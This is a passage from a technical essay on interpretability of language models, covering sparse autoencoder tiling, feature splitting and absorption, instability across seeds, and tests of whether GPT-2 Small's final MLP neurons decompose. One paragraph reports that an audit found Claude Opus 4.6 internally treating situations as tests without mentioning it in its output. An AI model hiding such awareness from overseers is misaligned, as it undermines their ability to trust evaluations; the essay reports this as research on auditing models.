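A ring of directions does not by itself show that features are related, because the toy model of superposition also arranged five unrelated features in a pentagon. But the weekday points lie in calendar order, which would not be expected of unrelated features. Engels and colleagues also confirmed, by intervening on the circles, that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use them to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. On a circle, moving two days forward from any weekday is a rotation of about 103 degrees.

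### How an SAE breaks up a circle

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart. Latents can't take negative values, so two latents at right angles cover only a quarter of the circle instead of all of it. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can rebuild every day exactly. The day that lies on an axis needs one active latent, and each of the others needs two. The total activation averages 1.27 per day.

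Seven latents, each pointing at one day, also rebuild every day exactly. Only one latent is active for each day, with an activation of 1. The latents for neighbouring days stay off because their directions have a dot product of 0.62 with that day's direction, which is below the threshold of 0.7. Both the L1 penalty and the count of active latents therefore favour seven separate latents over any description of the circle as a whole. Each latent would probably get an excellent score for a description such as "Wednesday", but the seven descriptions together would not show that the model keeps the days in a ring.

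When the property varies continuously, there is no natural number of latents. If seven latents cover a continuous circle and only one may be active at a time, a point midway between two of them loses 19% of its squared length. With 14 latents the worst loss is 5%, and with 28 it is 1.3%. A larger dictionary can always reduce the error further by dividing the circle more finely. Turning all 14 directions by ten degrees would also give an equally good dictionary with different latents.

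Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this "tiling". A manifold here is a curved, low-dimensional shape on which a concept's activations lie. They cite several 2025 studies that found such shapes in language models, including more circles for periodic concepts. In Llama 3.1 8B they found curves for ages, temperatures, colours and dates. Moving an activation from Wednesday's average position to Thursday's changed the model's predictions smoothly, which suggests that the model uses the shape.

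Bhalla and colleagues then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19. In the ideal case, a shape that fits in three dimensions would take about three latents, all of which help to rebuild every point on it. But the reconstruction kept improving as they added latents well beyond three. Some of the latents for years responded to the last digit, and so fired every ten years, while others responded to the decade. Many overlapped, so the SAEs did not split the curve into the kind of separate pieces seen in the example of the seven days. The researchers call this messier result "dilution".

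In an experiment on artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals, the number of active latents in a TopK SAE controlled how the SAE represented each shape. With few active latents, the SAE split each shape into pieces. With a moderate number, a compact group of latents covered the whole shape. With many, redundant latents fired together and each became less specific. Nobody knows the right number for a real model, and it may differ from one concept to another.

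The latents together preserve the shape, so one can try to reassemble it from them. Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that fire together more or less often than expected from their individual frequencies. Without labels, this recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and revealed a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping latents by similarity of direction, which Engels and colleagues had used to find the weekdays, did not give the correct groups in this test. But the test involved only three latents for each of three concepts, so it doesn't settle which method is better in general. Bhalla and colleagues also regard regrouping as an unreliable workaround.

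### Splitting

Researchers saw feature splitting, the division of a concept into finer latents, as soon as they compared dictionaries of different sizes. In the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in a dictionary of 512 latents and three in a dictionary of 4,096. Of the three, one fired mostly on letters, one mostly on digits, and one on base64 that encodes ordinary text. Even larger dictionaries had many base64 latents. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the San Francisco latent in the smallest dictionary had two finer counterparts in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

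Splitting can reveal useful distinctions that a smaller dictionary hides. A person looking at base64 would hardly notice which strings encode text, but the distinction helps a model predict what follows. Splitting also means that a model's base64 features can be counted only relative to a chosen dictionary size.

According to Engels, Smith and Tegmark, Bart Bussmann and colleagues found that the latents of a larger dictionary include both finer versions of old latents and entirely new ones, so a small dictionary is not just a coarser map of the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask, Bussmann and others argued more generally that latents are not canonical units, meaning a single, complete list of features that can't be divided further. Latents do not form such a list because they change with the size of the dictionary and latents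 from different dictionaries can be combined.

### Absorption

Splitting can also make the remaining general latent less reliable. David Chanin and colleagues described this in *A Is for Absorption* (2024), using the first letters of words. A latent may appear to fire on words that begin with S but not fire on "short", because a separate latent for "short" has absorbed the general feature.

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let $h$ be the direction for "begins with S" and $u$ the direction for whatever else is particular to "short", at right angles and each of length 1. The word "sun" gives $h$, if we ignore what is particular to it, and "short" gives $h + u$. If one latent points along $h$ and a second along $u$, both fire on "short", with a total activation of 2. If the second latent instead points halfway between $h$ and $u$, it can rebuild "short" by itself with an activation of 1.41,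 as long as the first latent stays off.

The encoder can do this in one step. The first latent scores 1 on "sun" and 0 on "short" if its encoder pattern is $h - u$. The second scores 0 on "sun" and 1.41 on "short" if its pattern is $1.41\,u$. The reconstruction is perfect in both cases, the dictionary is no larger, and the penalty is lower.

This resembles the merged "green square" latent, but there the SAE still needed latents for other green things and other squares. Here the saving requires no extra latents, because "short" always begins with S. The same saving is possible whenever one feature implies another, so absorption could also affect "Paris" and "France", or a particular insult and "abusive language". A monitor that relied on the general "abusive language" latent would then miss the insults common enough to have their own latents.

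Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, change this trade-off by training nested dictionaries. The first few hundred latents, for example, have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first few thousand, and so on, and the loss adds up the errors at every size. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains the latent for S but not the one for "short". Its squared error on "short" is 2 if the S latent doesn't fire and 1 if it does, so training now pushes the S latent to fire on that word.

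The drawback is that "short" takes two active latents in the full dictionary instead of one, which leaves fewer for the rest of the activation. Nesting also gives no protection when the general and the specific latent enter at the same dictionary size, and it does not address curved features enough to keep them whole. Bhalla and colleagues included Matryoshka SAEs among the five designs in their experiments on Llama.

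### The same data with another random start

Dictionaries can differ even when they are the same size, as Nelson and colleagues found on Pythia-160M. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose had already shown in 2025 that changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, is enough to produce substantially different latents.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token, using the same data order every time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent whose direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. The best match among 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.15, so a match at 0.7 is not a coincidence.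 It can still be loose, because at that cosine the projection of one direction onto the other keeps only about half of its squared length.

On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were "stable", reappearing in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were "unstable", reappearing in at most 5%. After training on 10 billion tokens, ten times the usual amount, about 8% were still unstable.

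The unstable latents matter less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues more than made up for this difference by switching off four unstable latents for every stable one, but removing the stable latents still did much more harm to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

Stable and unstable latents also have different descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of the unstable group and 32% of the stable group. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart from the descriptions alone with 88% accuracy. A researcher with only one dictionary can therefore get some idea of which latents are unstable from their descriptions, without training 95 more dictionaries.

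### A shared region with different axes

An unstable latent might be an accident of training, or it might be one of several ways to describe something real. To see what the second case would look like, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had their own directions, another 20 all lay in a single plane, and eight features were active at a time. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 features almost every time, but the latents for the crowded plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. Each SAE had found the plane but divided it up differently, just as the 14 directions can be turned around a circle.

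In GPT-2, the unstable latents of one run spanned much the same space as those of another. The main directions of variation in the first set accounted for the second set almost as well as the second set's own directions did. But the space is large, with an effective dimension of 59% to 65% of the stream's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. Two random subspaces of that size would also overlap a great deal, so this is weaker evidence than the plane in the artificial data. Gerasimov and colleagues accept that their explanation may not hold for every unstable latent.

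Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved features explain some of this instability, since a curve can be tiled in many equivalent ways. They extend the argument to failures of steering. If an activation is at Wednesday on the circle of weekdays and someone adds the Thursday latent at full strength, the result points midway between the two days but is 1.8 times as far from the centre, where no real activation lies. Reaching Thursday also requires removing Wednesday. This is a good reason to expect single-latent steering to be erratic for days and dates, but it is less obviously relevant to the test with countries and continents, where DAS, unlike the SAEs, separated the two facts using directions in the same stream.

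The amount of instability also depends on the kind of SAE. These are some of the results from the same layer of GPT-2:

| SAE | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 2.8% | 72% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work with several different numbers of active latents. The older L1 method is by far the most consistent across training runs, but it reconstructs the activations worst. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided this trade-off by pooling latents from several runs, building a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often, and training it briefly. The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE. However, this method takes several times the computation of training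 a single SAE, and the latents that recur across runs are not necessarily accurate.

### Why the matches of 2023 still hold

These results seem to conflict with those of Bricken and colleagues, who found good matches between latents from two separately trained language models. Changing the model should make agreement harder than changing only the SAE's seed.

Part of the answer is that the earlier agreement was incomplete. The median correlation of 0.72 means a typical latent's best match accounted for only about half the variation in its activity, and half the latents had weaker matches. The higher correlations were for the four hand-picked latents. A mix of stable latents that match well and others that match poorly would produce both figures.

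The methods also differed. Bricken and colleagues used the L1 penalty, which gave the most stable dictionaries in GPT-2. They compared when latents fire, because the axes of different models don't correspond, while Gerasimov and colleagues compared directions. Two latents can fire on nearly the same text and still point in quite different directions, especially if each combines with different neighbouring latents to reconstruct the activations. The 2023 result therefore supports the claim that many latents recur, while the later results refute the stronger claim that whole dictionaries recur.

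Recurrence across seeds is a useful control because it can distinguish a trained model from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Heap and colleagues had been unable to make this distinction with automated interpretability.

### When a dictionary is false

A dictionary can leave some error and differ between seeds without being false. Suppose two SAEs tile a circle of years differently, so that one has a latent for the years around 1905 and the other has one for the years around 1908. Both can give an accurate account of when their latents fire and the effect of removing them. They would be false only if we took them to mean that the model has a separate feature for each stretch of years, unconnected to the next.

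By contrast, absorption can produce a latent that is stable across runs but wrongly described. If the penalty favours an S latent that doesn't fire on "short", it does so in every run, so the latent could reappear under all seeds and take part in a perfect reconstruction. The description "begins with S" would still be wrong about when the latent fires, and it would be a mistake to conclude that the model had overlooked the first letter of "short". Comparing runs wouldn't reveal these errors, because the training objective rewards the same gap in each one.

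Testing whether a dictionary is false therefore means checking a specific claim it implies against the model. One such claim is that an activation is just a sparse sum of latents, in which any combination will do. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) compares real activations with artificial ones assembled from latents. Real activations are surrounded by a plateau, a region in which small changes hardly affect the output. The artificial activations lacked this plateau, even when the researchers chose latents with realistic statistics and geometry. The result is evidence against the claim that activations are just "bags of SAE latents", but it leaves open whether the individual latents are right. The dictionary omits something about which latents occur together, or how strongly, that affects the model's output.

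### Anthropic's change of priorities

A complete and unique dictionary matters most to people who want to explain a whole network. Explaining whole networks was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, which produced the studies of the one-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet. On December 3, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from this aim over the past year. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, along with research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

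One of Lindsey's reasons is urgency. Newer models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems, and recent incidents have increased the need to find out why a model misbehaved. The other reason is that a full account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar move away from reverse-engineering whole networks. Both decisions are about what is worth attempting. They cast doubt on whether a full account can be reached, but they are not evidence that the latents found so far are false.

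Lindsey reports that translating a model's activity into text has proved more tractable, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. A copy of the language model turns a residual-stream activation into a written description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The method helped the team audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and revealed cases in which the model internally treated a situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

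Using descriptions avoids having to choose a dictionary size, because a description can mention that today is Wednesday and that the deadline is two days away without a latent for either. But training here also rewards reconstruction, and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. Two different descriptions could reconstruct the same activation equally well, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with independent methods.

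## Claims that a group of neurons cannot be broken down

Even an incomplete or unstable dictionary can show that some of a layer's activity has readable parts, but showing that a group of neurons has no such parts takes a different kind of evidence. *Darkness Visible* comes close to making that second claim about the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, so it is a useful case for working out what evidence the claim would need.

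### The leftover neurons of GPT-2 Small

In *Darkness Visible*, Peter Balogh gives roles to 27 of the layer's 3,072 neurons and describes the other 3,045 as "distributed, not individually legible". The paper calls these "residual neurons", meaning only that they remained after Balogh had picked out the rest. They are ordinary MLP neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, not coordinates of the residual stream.

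Balogh picked the 27 neurons mainly by when they fire relative to one another. *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026) fitted the best linear approximation to the layer, then compared the tokens on which the layer is closest to that approximation with those on which it is furthest from it. Seven neurons were each active on 75% to 99% of the closest tokens but only 16% to 26% of the furthest tokens. Neuron 2123 was active on 0.4% of the closest tokens and 81% of the furthest. It fired on 95% of tokens when none of the seven was active, and on 0.5% when all seven were. *Darkness Visible* adds 19 neurons that tend to fire when neuron 2123 does.

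Good controls support this pattern. In 1,000 random sets of eight neurons with similar firing rates, the eighth neuron's rate never varied by more than 54 percentage points, compared with 94 for the real set. An untrained GPT-2 Small had no such pattern. But these controls cover only the named neurons. The rest were put in the leftover group because they did not meet the criteria, and a neuron that responded only to chess openings would have been put there too.

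The neurons' names are also less certain than the pattern. In the earlier paper, Balogh labelled neuron 2 "general punctuation" and neuron 2460 "content words", and acknowledged that the labels came from reading the top examples, without independent validation. *Darkness Visible* describes the same two neurons as monitoring "clausal continuation" and "relational embedding". Whether a neuron counts as legible therefore depends partly on how generously the reader interprets it.

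The remaining neurons probably account for most of the layer's contribution to the model's predictions. Removing neuron 2123 and the 19 that fire with it raises the model's perplexity by only 2.1%. Removing the whole layer raises it by 10% on tokens where all seven of the usually active neurons fire, and by 43% on tokens where those seven do not fire together.

### The test with 160 facts

*Darkness Visible* supports its description of the leftover neurons with a test on 160 factual prompts. For each prompt, Balogh added up the neurons' contributions to the residual stream, starting with the largest, and checked how highly the sum ranked the right answer among all tokens in the vocabulary. The answer reached the top ten for 18 prompts, and its median rank was about 1,900. Many of the successes had few plausible answers, such as "second" after "300,000 km per". All 15 prompts about capital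 cities failed, and "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for France. The study covers one model and uses text from one collection of Wikipedia articles.

The leftover neurons mostly fail to produce the answers even when added together, so this test can't show whether thousands of them share each fact. Balogh concludes that this layer doesn't retrieve facts, but strengthens or weakens what attention has already brought into the residual stream. As evidence, Balogh took 20 prompts and switched off the 20 neurons that an attribution method credited most with each answer. The right answer became more likely for 17 of the prompts. Balogh's conclusion makes it odd that the paper also describes knowledge as entangled across the leftover neurons. If the layer stores few facts, failing to find them in it is weak evidence about whether its activity has readable parts.

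Adding neurons in order of output size is also a poor way to find a small subset that matters. When neuron 2123 is strongly active, five of the named neurons supply 54% of the layer's output by size, but removing them raises perplexity by only 0.2%. Another ten supply 23%, but removing them raises perplexity by 1.3%.

### Where the argument for irreducibility fails

*Darkness Visible* does not claim that the leftover neurons are impossible to decompose. Balogh trained no sparse autoencoder, lists this as a limitation, and expects SAEs to be most valuable for exactly these neurons. Still, the findings could suggest a stronger argument:

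1. No single neuron in the group has a usable description.
2. No small subset of the neurons reproduces the group's output.
3. The information is therefore distributed over many neurons.
4. Therefore no interpretable decomposition exists.

The first statement is hard to establish because it covers every description someone might still think of. The Llama neuron that responds to fragments like "LAB" and "CAB" looked mixed until a describer tried describing it by spelling instead of topic. Balogh's criteria for the leftover neurons were about firing patterns, and the paper reports no scores for descriptions of individual neurons.

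The second statement can be true of a group with simple parts. Suppose one set of neurons promotes countries and another promotes things connected with the Colosseum. On a prompt that asks which country the Colosseum is in, they might add these amounts to the scores of three candidates:

| | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Connected with the Colosseum | 2 | 0 | 3 |
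| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Neither set alone ranks Italy first, but their sum does, and each set has a clear description. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that language models recall facts in this general way, by adding up several independent mechanisms that all favour the right answer. A test for a single small part that gives the whole answer by itself would miss all of these mechanisms.

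The fourth statement doesn't follow from the first three, even if they are true. The neurons are only one set of directions in a space of 3,045 dimensions, and testing them leaves the other directions untested. The tilted French and code features are a simple counterexample, since neither unit is readable but two other directions are. The Arabic-script latent is a counterexample from a real model, where the nearest neuron responds to a mixture of languages.

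Neuroscientists have met the same problem in recordings from the prefrontal cortex. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers could still decode task variables from these recordings after leaving out every neuron that was selective on its own. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test, whether the unit is a neuron, a learned feature or a whole population. They also warn that decoding a variable does not establish that the system uses it. Anyone claiming that a group of neurons cannot be broken down therefore needs to search for other directions that affect the output.

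### What a search can and cannot rule out

A failed SAE is evidence only against sparse linear dictionaries of roughly that size, trained in that way. The BatchTopK SAE that found three of 3,200 known directions in artificial data missed 3,197 that existed. The activity might also have readable parts that are active too often for a sparse code, or that aren't directions at all. Suppose two neurons take only the values 0 and 1, and a property is present when exactly one of them is on. The property is simple to describe, but no weighted sum of the two neurons can separate the cases where it is present from those where it is absent. The sums for (1, 0) and (0, 1) add up to the same total as the sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so they can't both be higher than both of the others.

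This last possibility matters less in GPT-2 Small's final MLP than elsewhere. After this layer, the model only normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score for each token. Apart from the rescaling, it can use the neurons' activations only through weighted sums, so if a property has no direction of its own, the rest of the model cannot compute it from these neurons.

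A successful SAE can also establish less than it seems to. Even if every latent had an accurate description, the SAE could be only a list of cases, like the unlimited dictionary that Gao and colleagues imagined. For some tasks, such a list may be the best explanation there is.

### Memorised facts

The best argument that some groups of neurons really cannot be broken down comes from tasks of that kind. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, and isolated five early MLP layers, with about 50,000 neurons, that turn the two tokens of a name into a readable direction for the sport.

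The layers can't do this by scoring the first name and the surname separately and adding the scores. If they did, the scores of Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have the same total as those of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. A unit with a positive score for both real basketball players would also have one for at least one of the invented names. Something has to detect the combination, and a single neuron could do it. With inputs of 0 or 1,

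$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{first name is Michael} + \text{surname is Jordan} - 1)$$

is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else.

The Google DeepMind team tested a rough picture in which each neuron recognises some athletes and supplies all the facts about them. If this were right, the same neurons should matter for every fact about Michael Jordan. But across nine facts, mostly different neurons mattered for each one. The neurons that act directly on the output also did only part of the work of combining the first and last names. For the median neuron, about 23% of the effect of having both names together arose at its own nonlinearity, and earlier layers had computed the rest.

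The team then considered a two-stage process, in which the first layers scramble each name into an arbitrary code and later layers look up the code. If this were right, a linear probe for the sport would do no better than chance until the lookup began. Instead, the probe improved gradually from layer to layer, which ruled out the pure version of the idea. A partial version may be true, but the team found it very hard to test.

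One neuron, however, is fairly readable. It fires more on baseball players than on other athletes, and is more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete about 89% of the time. Holding it at its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. On Wikipedia it also fires on unrelated text, such as "External" in "External links".

Google DeepMind gives a general reason for the failure to get further, which is that in a pure memorisation task, knowing some answers doesn't help with new ones. No general property of the inputs predicts the answer, so the intermediate steps have nothing general to represent. One can always describe a neuron exactly by listing its value for each athlete, for example 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge, but there may be no shorter description. If the three sports were equally common and the names gave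 no hints, specifying 1,500 answers would take 1,500 × log₂3, or about 2,400 bits, however the network stored them, so no complete explanation could be shorter than the table of answers.

This is a precise sense in which some neurons could be irreducible, but it covers less than the fourth statement does. The argument is about the steps of the computation, while the result, the athlete's sport, is a direction that a simple probe can read. Few real tasks are pure memorisation, either. Some surnames hint at the athlete's sport, and English plurals follow a rule with exceptions like "children". A model could represent the plural rule even if it has to memorise the exceptions.

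An SAE could do very well on the athletes by learning one latent for each. A single active latent would perfectly reconstruct the neurons' activity for each athlete, and "Michael Jordan" would accurately describe when his latent fires and what it promotes. But these 1,500 latents for 1,500 facts would not explain how the layers find the answer or predict what happens for a new athlete. One way to detect such an SAE is to add more athletes and check whether the number of latents has to grow in proportion.

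It is unclear how far the argument applies to GPT-2 Small's last MLP. If Balogh is right that the layer mostly adjusts answers that attention has already supplied, there is less reason to expect it to contain a table of facts. The leftover neurons may still have memorised some arbitrary pairings. In Balogh's test, they ranked "Tor", the start of "Torvalds", first after "created by Linus".

### Holism

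Philosophers have a separate reason to doubt that activity in a language model divides into meaningful parts. Holism about meaning is the view that an expression gets its meaning from its relations to many other expressions. Language models seem to fit this view, since they represent words with similar meanings by vectors that lie close together. SAEs suggest instead that the vector for "king" is a sum of parts such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader".

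Adding up the latents reconstructs the activation, but this does not make the latents its units of meaning. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, considers the argument that it does. By analogy, suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten vertical strips. Many strips would be identical, and one could rebuild many words from a shared stock, but the strips would not be parts of the words' meanings.

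Grindrod then looks at what actual latents respond to. For the word "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, four latents in the one-layer model's dictionary were noticeably active. They stood roughly for forms of "grow", the ending "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs involving the body. The first latent supplies most of the word's meaning, so the word hardly breaks down into anything simpler. A random sample of 25 Gemma Scope latents included ones for salt, roofing and air conditioning, which are unlikely to be basic parts of other meanings.

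The example of the strips is a good objection to relying on reconstruction alone, but a weaker one to latents that also pass causal tests, because a strip has no predictable effect on anything. When researchers hold a latent at a high value and the output changes as its description predicts, they have evidence for the latent beyond accurate reconstruction.

Holism is also compatible with decomposition. A banknote has value only because of its place in a monetary system, but one can still pick it out and count it. A latent's meaning might also depend on its relations to thousands of others, even if the latent has its own direction, description and effect. Grindrod accepts that many latents are interpretable and treats them as meaningful units on a par with words. He concludes that latents are not the atoms of word meaning, which does not imply that a group of neurons has no readable parts.

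### Structure in groups of neurons

Other researchers have found readable structure in groups of GPT-2 Small's neurons without training an SAE. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave the model sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where valid endings are those above 32. On average, the total probability the model gave to valid endings was 82 percentage points higher than the total for invalid ones.

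Hanna and colleagues traced this mainly to the last four MLPs, with attention heads supplying the start year. In the second-to-last MLP, they replaced each neuron's direct contribution to the output with its contribution for a start year ending in 01. Most neurons made almost no difference. None of those that mattered could compare two years alone, because a neuron always writes the same vector and its activation only changes the amount. A sum of neurons can do it, however. Suppose there are three possible start years, 10, 40 and 70, and three possible endings, 20, 50 and 80:

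| Neuron | Active when the start year is | Ending it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 |
| B | 10 or 40 | 50 |
| C | 10, 40 or 70 | 80 |

For a start year of 40, B and C promote 50 and 80, the two valid endings. The sum is also right for the other start years, although no neuron represents "greater than".

The real neurons are messier, but the ten most important ones together gave a rough version of the comparison, and adding more made it sharper. Hanna and colleagues also saw neurons combine this way in the other MLPs. The last MLP, the layer Balogh studied, mostly promotes the first 50 or so years after the start year. Some of Balogh's 27 neurons may be involved, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the layer's only readable function is routing.

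"Greater than" slightly overstates what the circuit does. When a sentence gives the year an event ended and the model must predict when it started, the same circuit wrongly makes the model favour later years. Hanna and colleagues also could not rule out that the MLPs have memorised which years follow which. Even then, the memorised lookup table would have an order that people can describe, unlike the one for athletes.

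The greater-than study began with a chosen task. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, looked for neuron groups without choosing a task for each one. They recorded MLP activations in a matrix $A$, with one row per neuron and one column per token, and approximated it as

$$A \approx ZY$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a pattern of weights over the neurons. Each column of $Y$ gives the amount of every feature on one token, and these amounts can't be negative. The method keeps only the largest weights in each feature (5% in GPT-2 Small, or about 150 neurons). Unlike an SAE, it has no encoder and fits the amounts directly to the recorded tokens.

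Shafran and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They had a language model describe each feature, then write new sentences that fitted the description and others that were unrelated to it. In Llama and Gemma, more than three quarters of the features matched the fitting sentences better than the unrelated ones, and the results for GPT-2 Small were similar. The features also steered Llama and Gemma better than SAE latents did.

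In the larger model, GPT-2 Large, some neurons belonged to the features for all seven days of the week and others to only one. Amplifying the shared neurons raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised the score of that day's name by 0.5 to 4.5 and usually lowered the others. Someone reading the shared neurons one at a time could not have told which day the model was processing, but the combination of shared and specific neurons has a clear structure.

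The tests were small. For the main comparison, Shafran and colleagues used at most 400 features and 200 sentences about 20 chosen concepts, so readable features were easier to find than in ordinary text. The SAEs they trained on the same activations had only 100 latents and were hard to train on so little data. The results are good evidence that some groups of MLP neurons have readable structure, but not that most of a layer's activity does.

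### A test of the leftover neurons

To test whether the 3,045 leftover neurons have a readable decomposition, one would train SAEs on their activations and leave the 27 named neurons as they are. The text should include code and dialogue as well as encyclopaedia articles, since an SAE can't learn a latent for Python from text without Python. The SAEs should use dictionaries of several sizes and designs, because a single failure could be due to the training rather than the neurons.

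As in the one-layer models, $W_{out}$ discards most of the dimensions of the neurons' activity, here at least 2,277 of 3,045. Giving more weight to errors that remain after multiplication by $W_{out}$ could keep the SAE from using too many latents for the discarded dimensions.

The latents then need to outperform four alternatives under the same description test:

- the leftover neurons themselves, across their whole range of activation;
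- random directions in the same space;
- latents from an SAE trained on the same layer of an untrained GPT-2 Small;
- features from the factorisation that Shafran and colleagues used.

The test needs the untrained model for comparison because that model's latents can score well just by identifying the current token. For the same reason, the test should separately report latents that respond to a single token. Training each SAE from several random seeds would show which latents recur and which depend on the seed.

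Good average scores could still come from latents that do little, so the main result should be how much of the neurons' contribution the described latents explain. Let $L_{avg}$ be the model's loss when every leftover neuron stays at its average, and $L_{orig}$ the loss of the untouched model. Let $L_{desc}$ be the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the leftover neurons' activations, and only latents with descriptions that pass the test keep their own values while the rest stay at their averages. The share explained is

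$$\frac{L_{avg} - L_{desc}}{L_{avg} - L_{orig}}$$

If $L_{avg}$ were 3.60, $L_{desc}$ were 3.52 and $L_{orig}$ were 3.40, the described latents would explain 40% of what the leftover neurons contribute. The same calculation for the alternatives would show whether 40% is impressive.

The causal part is unusually easy in this layer because, as in the one-layer model, the weights give a good prediction of which tokens a latent promotes. Researchers could write down the prediction, remove the latent and compare the result with the prediction. No later layers can compensate for the removal. Hu and colleagues note that such compensation is a problem in experiments that switch off attention heads.

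If the latents did no better than random directions across sizes, designs and seeds, that would be good evidence that the leftover neurons have no sparse linear decomposition that people can interpret. If the share explained rose only because each larger dictionary added latents for more individual words and phrases, the layer would look more like a memorised table. If the share explained was high and the latents also worked on new names and phrases, that would refute the claim that these neurons cannot be broken down, at least for most of what they do.

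Existing SAEs already allow part of this test. Shafran and colleagues used a set that OpenAI trained on the outputs of GPT-2 Small's MLPs. Before the threshold, a latent's score is a weighted sum of those outputs. If $e$ is its encoder pattern, $a_n$ the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n$ the vector that the neuron writes, then

$$\text{score} = \text{constant} + \sum_n a_n\,(e \cdot w_n)$$

One can therefore calculate how much of any latent's score comes from the leftover neurons and how much from the 27. A single latent would disprove the claim that the group has no readable parts if its description were accurate, its effect matched that description, and its score depended mostly on the leftover neurons. Estimating how much of what the group does can be explained by such latents would still require the full test.
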